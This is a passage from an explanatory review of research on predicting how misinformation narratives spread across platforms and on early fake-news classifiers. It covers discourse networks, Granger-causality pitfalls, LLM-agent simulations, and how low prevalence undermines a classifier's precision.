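The 48-hour rule is meant to exclude simultaneous reactions to the same event, but it also excludes fast copying, such as when someone copies a claim from Telegram to X an hour after it first appears. The first platform in the data may also not be the actual first. If a narrative gets 20 posts on X in its first two days and the collection includes a random 5% of posts, there is a 36% chance that the collection contains none of the 20. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that "source" means only the first platform in their data.

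To predict emergences, they used different language models and a different grouping program, so that the predictions would not depend on the same groups as the answers. The method then has four steps:

1. Describe each user by the narratives they post about, giving more weight to rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 users discuss a narrative, each post about it counts for log(1,000/10), or 4.6. If 500 discuss it, each post counts for 0.7.
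2. Link users who have similar descriptions, whether or not they use the same platform. Gerard and colleagues call the result a discourse network. Its links show shared interests, not contact.
3. For a user on the target platform, find the most similar users on the source platform. Count these neighbours, and count how many of them posted about the narrative in the past seven days.
4. Give both counts to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It predicts whether the narrative will reach ten posts on the target platform within 3, 7 or 14 days.

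If Ben on X has 15 neighbours on Telegram and six of them discussed the Helene claim this week, the classifier receives the numbers 15 and 6. It needs no evidence that Ben has ever used Telegram.

The test period was October and November 2024, and each prediction used only earlier data. The table shows each method's AUROC (0.5 is guessing).

| Method | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
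| Growth and engagement on the source platform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neural network using the sequence of posts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hawkes process | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Independent cascade | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Users linked by shared web addresses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Users linked by similar hashtag sequences | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Users linked by similar posts | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
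| Users linked by any of these three signals | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Past frequency of emergence for each pair of platforms | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Discourse network from original text | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Discourse network from extracted claims | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| The same, with past frequencies | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The 94% in the paper's abstract comes from the last row, which includes the history of each pair of platforms. That history alone, with no information about the narrative, scores 0.79 at seven days. The discourse network improves on the best competing method by 27% at three days but by 9% at 14 days. The low scores of the two diffusion models are weak evidence against such models, because the researchers used fixed parameters. In the independent cascade, for instance, they set the chance of passing a story on at 0.3 within a platform and 0.1 between platforms.

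For the seven-day predictions, about 16% of the cases were real emergences. Of the 1% of cases that the discourse network ranked highest, 80% were real emergences, as were 60% of the top 5%. Gerard and colleagues also report that reviewing the top 5% finds 40% of all emergences, which is inconsistent with these figures. The top 5% could contain only 31% of all emergences even if every case in it were real, and would contain about 19% if 60% were.

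Users with no active neighbours went on to post about a narrative 13.5% of the time, while users with six or more did so 21.7% of the time, which makes their odds about 1.8 times as high. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 22.4, which makes the link between neighbours and behaviour look stronger than it is. That ratio comes from a regression on the proportion of active neighbours, so it compares a user whose neighbours have all posted with one none of whose neighbours have.

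### What a correct prediction establishes

The system scores how likely a narrative is to appear on another platform. It does not judge whether the narrative is true, so accurate news can also get a high score. The narratives whose spread it correctly predicted include a conspiracy theory that the government created storms and a forecast that the conservative policy plan Project 2025 would create jobs.

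A correct prediction that a story will reach a platform does not show how it got there. Gerard and colleagues ran their system on past data and found that, on 2 September 2024, it would have flagged a false rumour on Telegram that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. The system predicted that the rumour would emerge on X within three days, and it began circulating there on 5 September. But the rumour had started in local Facebook groups, and the posts on X used screenshots from Facebook, which was not in the data. The rumour may therefore have reached X directly from Facebook.

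Gerard and colleagues tested their cases further with Granger causality, which checks whether the past of one series of counts improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past allows. Of the 2,943 emergences, 2,056 (70%) passed. The paper reports this as 19.3%, which is the share of all 10,679 narratives.

Despite its name, the test detects prediction, not cause. An example with a similar pattern of delays to one in *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) shows the problem. Suppose that television reports lead to posts on Telegram after two days and on X after four, and that nobody copies anything between the two platforms:

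| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television reports (not in the data) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posts on Telegram | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Posts on X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The number of posts on X is always twice the number on Telegram two days earlier. In a longer series with this pattern, the story would pass both the 48-hour rule and the Granger test, even though deleting every Telegram post would change nothing on X. A stricter significance threshold would not help, because it guards against coincidence and this pattern is not a coincidence, and more data would only make the false link look more certain.

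In a medical example from *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026), breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so a researcher who doesn't measure breathing may find that heart rate predicts blood pressure, or the reverse. Elvira also describes a case in which the unmeasured factor is a step between cause and effect. If Telegram posts prompted a television report that X users then discussed, Telegram did affect X, but indirectly.

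Other timing methods have the same problem. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* used transfer entropy, a related measure that can also detect nonlinear patterns. Of 1,552 narratives that appeared on either X or Truth Social at least 24 hours before the other, 238 (15%) passed the test. Hawkes estimates also have this problem. Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, prove that, as the time intervals shrink, a Hawkes process becomes a model that predicts each count from earlier counts, much as a standard Granger test does. They note that almost all Hawkes methods assume that no relevant stream of events is missing.

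A single organisation can also be the common cause of posts on different platforms. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, ran opposing protest pages on Facebook and joke accounts on Reddit (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). If one office posts a claim on Telegram on Monday and on X on Wednesday, the timing looks like transmission between users. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a way to look for the operator using only when accounts post and whether they post, reply or repost. Models trained on Twitter accounts ranked the agency's Reddit accounts above ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.90–0.94. The method can flag a likely operation but can't reliably identify which one, because another operation kept the same working hours.

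*Bridging the Narrative Divide* seems to offer more direct evidence with its 2,864 "bridge users", who made up 0.33% of all users but were the first to post 68% of the migrating narratives on the receiving platform. But when the researchers checked 200 of them by hand, only six seemed to have accounts on both platforms. The others may have read the second platform without an account, or heard the story somewhere else.

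### Better evidence of transmission

One remedy is to measure the outside causes. An earlier paper, *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling!* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), added Google search activity to models of how people respond to misleading Facebook posts. This separates a general rise in interest from the effect of a particular post, but only to the extent that searches reflect that interest. Jin and Huang's method can detect an unmeasured stream of events from the correlations it causes among the measured streams. The method works only if each hidden stream has suitable stand-ins in the data, and four platforms may not provide them for television, Facebook and private messages at once.

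Posts sometimes contain direct evidence, such as a link to a Telegram channel or a screenshot from another platform. In Hanley and Durumeric's data, the share of the news sites' outside links that led to Telegram rose from 4% to about 10% after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Such a link shows where one author found a claim, or at least which source the author chose to cite. Researchers could use these posts to test whether their timing methods identify the same source platforms that the posts credit.

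## Are the classifiers early and accurate enough to use on a live feed?

Current classifiers make too many errors to limit the spread of messages automatically, but they could help fact-checkers decide what to look at first. On a live feed, a classifier has to judge messages while they are still spreading, and a new message has a very small propagation tree. False messages are also usually a small minority. Benchmark scores largely do not reflect these difficulties.

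### Waiting for the tree to grow

Suppose Ana posts a false claim at noon. The tree is then a single post, and a classifier has only her words and her profile. Five minutes later, 40 people may have retweeted her directly, forming a star-shaped tree. By evening, the tree may contain branches, arguments and corrections, but much of the claim's eventual audience has already seen it. Ramezani, Rafiei and colleagues (2019) describe this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2019) warned that little propagation data exists early on, when a real-time system most needs it.

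Researchers test how well a classifier works early on by giving it only the posts made before a deadline. When Xia and Jia did this, every model had fairly low accuracy with the original post alone and improved as comments arrived. However, RAGCL and two other models became slightly less accurate on Twitter16 after 12 hours, probably because late comments added noise. Liu and colleagues found that most replies arrive within an hour. On two Twitter datasets, their model MSuf did almost as well with the first hour's comments as with all of them, but it needed more comments on the mixed Twitter and Reddit collection.

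Classifiers that don't use text may need longer. Rosenfeld and colleagues' best classifier took 24 hours to reach 89% of its full score. A complete record of how a post spread may also not be enough. In *It's Always April Fools' Day!* (2017), three standard classifiers using 28 measurements of how posts had spread did barely better than guessing, even after the spread had ended.

### Judging the first 40 spreaders

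Liu and Wu (2018), in *Early Detection of Fake News on Social Media Through Propagation Path Classification*, noticed that most early sharers retweet the original post directly and add no comment. On Twitter, the direct links may only reflect the way the platform records retweets, but the lack of comments is a real obstacle for classifiers that depend on replies. Liu and Wu therefore used the sharers' profiles, which are available as soon as each retweet appears. Their classifier works as follows:

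1. List the original poster and the first retweeters in order of time, up to about 40 users on Twitter or 30 on Weibo. If there are too few, repeat some of them until the list is full.
2. Describe each user with eight facts: the lengths of the username and profile description, the numbers of followers, accounts followed and posts, the age of the account, and whether it is verified and allows location data.
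3. Run a recurrent network through the list, one user at a time, and average its outputs. This picks up changes over the whole list.
4. Run a convolutional network over every group of three consecutive users, and average its outputs. This picks up local changes.
5. Join the two averages and convert them into a probability for each class.

A message took about five minutes to collect enough retweets for the classifier to judge it. The classifier was 84.2% accurate on Twitter15 and 86.3% on Twitter16, which have four classes, and 92.1% on Weibo, which has two. More retweets hardly improved these scores. The result was notable in 2018 because other researchers still counted a verdict within 24 hours as early.

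The five-minute figure applies to messages that became popular, because the datasets contain few others. Most messages on a live feed get fewer than 40 retweets. For a message with four retweets, the classifier would mostly process repeated copies of the same few users' data.

The datasets did not include user profiles, so Liu and Wu downloaded them afterwards. By then, an account's follower count or verified status may have changed, whereas a live classifier would have only the values from when the message was shared. Liu and Wu also split the data at random, so tweets about the same event could be in both the training and test sets.

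Other researchers got lower scores from the same model. Wang and colleagues found it 76.9% accurate on a different Twitter collection, half of it rumours. That is well above guessing but no better than a text model. It scored 47.7% on Twitter15 in the earlier comparison, which suggests that its performance varies a lot with the copy of the data and the test method. Liu and Wu also didn't test a version that ignores the order of the users, so the profiles alone may account for most of the accuracy.

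### Simulating the missing replies

Some researchers try to supply the tree before it exists. Earlier programs generated artificial trees with the same statistics as past ones, or had a language model write comments on a new article. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Spread*, simulate the users as well. Their system, AVOID, consists of agents, each of which is a language model (DeepSeek-V3) playing a particular user. The procedure has five steps:

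1. **Create the users.** Group real comments on the training articles by topic and viewpoint. For each group, the language model writes a description of a typical user, and revises it if the comments it produces in that role differ too much from the real ones.
2. **Set aside the easy articles.** A text classifier estimates the probability that an article is fake. If it is confident either way, its verdict stands. Only uncertain articles go on to the simulation.
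3. **Place the agents in a network.** The links between agents come from part of a real social network. Most agents are "diffusers", which can view, like, comment on or forward an article. A few are "verifiers", modelled on influential users, which can also use a fact-checking tool and issue warnings.
4. **Spread the article.** A few randomly chosen agents receive it first. When one of them shares it, its neighbours decide how to respond, and the program adds a link for each neighbour that engages. This continues up to a fixed depth.
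5. **Predict the label.** A graph neural network encodes the simulated network and another network encodes the article. AVOID combines the two encodings and classifies the article.

On the main collections, AVOID was 96.0% accurate on PolitiFact, 88.2% on GossipCop and 93.6% on a Weibo dataset. The best competing model on each collection scored 3.4, 1.8 and 1.8 points lower. The gap on PolitiFact amounts to about five of the 148 test articles.

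Gu and colleagues also compared AVOID with models that use real propagation data, giving those models only the earliest part of each article's spread. The table shows accuracy on smaller versions of the two FakeNewsNet collections. PSGT is a newer graph model designed to filter out irrelevant interactions.

| Model | PolitiFact, first 10% of spread | PolitiFact, first 30% | GossipCop, first 10% | GossipCop, first 30% |
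|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 66.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| UPFD | 86.0% | 88.6% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| PSGT | 86.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Best content-based model (no spread) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| AVOID (simulated spread only) | 90.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

With 10% of the real spread, every propagation model did worse than the best content-only model. With 30%, the best propagation models had just overtaken it. On a live feed, nobody can tell when a message has reached 30% of its spread, because its final reach is still unknown. AVOID led the best content-based model by 2.8 points on PolitiFact, or about three test articles, and by 1.5 points on GossipCop.

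The simulated replies come from the article, the invented users, the language model's knowledge and whatever the fact-checking tool returns, so they are not evidence of how real people reacted. If an article has an alarmist tone, the agents may respond to that tone, and the final classifier then gets the same clue from both the article and the replies.

AVOID's training makes such repetition more likely by penalising differences between the encodings of the simulated network and the text. Gu and colleagues included this penalty because they regard those differences mostly as noise. But real replies are valuable partly because they can contain information missing from the text, as when a witness points out that a photograph shows a different city.

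The gains could also come from fact-checking. Accuracy clearly fell when Gu and colleagues removed the verifiers, which have the fact-checking tool. The language model's training data may also have included fact-checks of these articles, since the articles are several years older than the model. A useful control would give the same language model the article and the tool, but no simulated network. Another would swap the simulated networks between articles and retrain the classifier.

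The test may also have leaked labels to the verifiers. When a verifier misclassifies an article, it compares its reasoning with the correct label and revises its strategy. Gu and colleagues used only training articles to create users and initially set up the agents, but they do not say whether they also restricted these revisions to training articles. If test articles contributed to the revisions, the scores are too high.

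On average, the simulated networks resemble real ones. For PolitiFact, the simulated networks have a depth of 4.5 and a structural virality of 2.9, compared with 4.2 and 2.8 in the real data. But the simulation can still be wrong about a particular article. A conspiracy story about a coup led by Barack Obama spread widely in reality but reached only a handful of simulated agents. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the story's implausibility and partly to the language model's safety training, which discourages it from passing on inflammatory claims. The simulation may therefore be least realistic for inflammatory falsehoods, which are the kind platforms most want to catch.

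The computing required is another obstacle. Simulating every article, instead of only the uncertain ones, improved accuracy by about 1% but used more than three times as much text from the language model, which suggests that the filter sends up to a third of articles to the simulation. A feed of a million messages could therefore require about 300,000 simulated networks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

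Many benchmarks contain about as many false messages as true ones. A real feed usually does not, and this greatly changes the meaning of a flag. Suppose that a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of false messages (the same as recall), and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of true messages alone. If it processes a million messages and 1% of them are false, the results are:

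| | False messages | True messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.3% of the flags are correct. With half a million false and half a million true messages, the same classifier, still 90% accurate, would flag 450,000 of the false messages and 50,000 of the true ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct.

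If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of false messages (the prevalence), then

precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

When false messages are rare, precision depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the example, increasing sensitivity to 100% would raise precision to only 9.2%, while increasing specificity to 99% would raise it to 47.6%.

Liu and Wu's results on Weibo correspond to a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 88.9%. In their balanced test, about 90% of the messages the classifier labeled fake were fake. If only 1% of all messages were fake, that share would fall to 8%. The AUROC does not reflect this drop because, unlike precision, it does not depend on prevalence, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out.

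Spam filtering shows how low the false-alarm rate needs to be. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a text classifier wrongly flagged only 0.82% of legitimate messages. If 5% of messages were spam, 86% of its flags would be correct, but with the same error rates and only 1% spam, that would fall to about 55%. None of the propagation classifiers described so far has come close to that false-alarm rate on new events.

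### How common misleading messages are

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the platform and on what counts as part of the feed. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) provides recent estimates. For each platform, professional fact-checkers judged 500 posts from October 2025 in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The last column applies the example's classifier to each platform.

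| Platform | Share of misleading posts | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 43% |
| X | 10.6% | 52% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 56% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 61% |
| TikTok | 25.0% | 75% |

These shares are much higher than they would be for a whole feed. Science Feedback and its partners used keywords to find posts on five contested topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine, and half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. They also made widely viewed posts more likely to be selected and left irrelevant posts out of the calculation.

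Amarasinghe and colleagues used similar data from spring 2025 and also calculated the share among all posts that fact-checkers labelled, including irrelevant ones. It ranged from 0.7% on LinkedIn to 11.2% on TikTok, with 5.9% on X. At 5.9%, only 36% of the example classifier's flags would be correct. Most of these posts came from keyword searches, so the share among everything people post is probably even lower.

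### The cost of limiting true messages

If a platform reduced the reach of every flagged message in the example, it would limit 11 true messages for each false one. That would be worthwhile only if the benefit of limiting a false message were at least 11 times the harm of limiting a true one. At the prevalence measured for X, the benefit would need to be about equal to the harm. These calculations assume that the classifier stays as accurate as it was on its benchmark, but many classifiers are much less accurate on later messages.

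The harm depends on which true messages the classifier flags. Limiting the spread of a correct flood warning for an hour could be worse than limiting that of a correct celebrity story for a week. If a classifier has learned the habits of an audience, its errors will also repeatedly affect the same communities.

Restricting a message early can make a classifier's error harder to discover. Once a platform limits a message, fewer people see it and reply, so the tree stops growing and evidence supporting the message may never appear. If the platform later trains a new classifier on these shortened trees, it may learn to recognise the restrictions instead of the falsehoods.

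### Coordinated accounts

People who control many accounts can alter the evidence a classifier uses. Liu and Wu warn that those who spread fake news can add fake comments, and consider user profiles harder to manipulate. But an early classification depends on very few users. Twenty coordinated accounts would make up half of a list of 40 spreaders, compared with 2% of a cascade of 1,000. Coordinated accounts could also cause a platform to limit a true message if they made it spread like a false one.

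Benchmarks rarely measure this risk because their trees come from past messages, spread by accounts that were not responding to the classifier. Gu and colleagues leave hostile agents for future work. A platform could separately look for accounts that repeatedly act together across many messages and give them less weight. It could also test how much a verdict changes when it removes a small group of accounts from the tree, since a verdict that depends on a few accounts is a poor basis for automatic action. Neither method is certain to work.

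### What platforms have said

In June 2019, Twitter bought Fabula AI, a London start-up whose founders included Michael Bronstein of Imperial College London and Federico Monti. The two had worked together at USI, a university in Lugano. USI's *Fabula AI* describes their method as a way to distinguish real from fake news without focusing on its content. Imperial College London's *Twitter buys AI startup founded by Imperial academic to tackle fake news* also presents tackling fake news as the purpose of the purchase.

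Twitter's own announcement was more general, describing Fabula's speciality as detecting "network manipulation". Twitter planned to work first on making conversations healthier, then on spam and abuse, and also expected to improve recommendations and the timeline. The announcement did not mention false news, a classifier already in use or an error rate. According to VentureBeat's *Twitter acquires Fabula AI, a machine learning startup*, Twitter seemed mainly to want the team, which joined its machine-learning group. The purchase is evidence that Twitter was interested in graph methods, but not that it used them to judge whether messages were true.

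What platforms do now is hard to judge from public reports. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a finding that platforms' EU transparency reports give no measure of the outcome for 68% of the actions they list against disinformation. Science Feedback notes that several platforms reduced their fact-checking programmes and the relevant staff in early 2025, which leaves fewer people to check the posts a classifier flags.

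### Uses that tolerate errors

A classifier with 8% precision can still save fact-checkers time. A team that can check 1,000 messages a day would find about 83 false ones by choosing from the flagged messages, compared with about 10 by choosing at random from the feed in the example. The team would still spend time checking true messages, but nobody's messages would lose reach while waiting to be checked.

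The team can also consider reach when ordering the queue. A message with a 10% chance of being false and 100,000 expected further views would lead to 10,000 views of a falsehood on average. A message with a 60% chance and 5,000 expected views would lead to 3,000, so the team should check the less suspicious message first. Propagation data helps here because early spread predicts reach much better than it predicts truth. Follower counts alone would be a poor guide, because Science Feedback found that accounts on X that repeatedly posted misleading content got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings.

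*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool designed for this kind of supervised use. Spitale and Germani consider methods that rely on how a message spreads poorly suited to early detection, and their tool uses only the text. A language model scores each text on 19 features, such as emotional language and threatening opponents, and the tool converts the scores into a risk from 0 to 100. A separate caution score rises when repeated assessments disagree or the text seems sarcastic. On 153 test texts, the tool's macro F1 was about 0.79.

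The risk scores would need adjusting on a real feed, because about half of the texts in the data were false. If a score of 80 means an 80% probability of being false in that data, the same evidence implies only about 4% when 1% of messages are false. Without adjustment, FakeSpotter would still label that text "very likely misinformation". The adjustment would not change the order of the scores, so they could still be used to rank a queue.

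Fact-checkers can monitor what is spreading without first judging whether it is true. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses the friendship paradox, which is that people's contacts tend to be better connected than they are. Links to rated news outlets appeared in a sample of well-placed users a median of 70 minutes earlier than in a random sample. The lead did not depend on the outlet's credibility, so the method can give fact-checkers more time but can't identify which stories are false.

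When analysts estimate how much misinformation a platform has by counting flags, a small mistake about the classifier's error rates can badly distort the result. In the example, the classifier flags 10.8% of messages, and an analyst who knows its exact error rates can calculate the correct prevalence of 1%. If the specificity is really 89% instead of the assumed 90%, the classifier flags 11.8%, and the same calculation gives 2.2%, more than double the true figure.

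A team that uses a classifier to order its queue also needs to estimate how many false messages the classifier misses. Checking the flagged messages measures precision but not sensitivity. In the example, only about one in 900 unflagged messages is false, so the team would have to check thousands of them at random for even a rough estimate of sensitivity.
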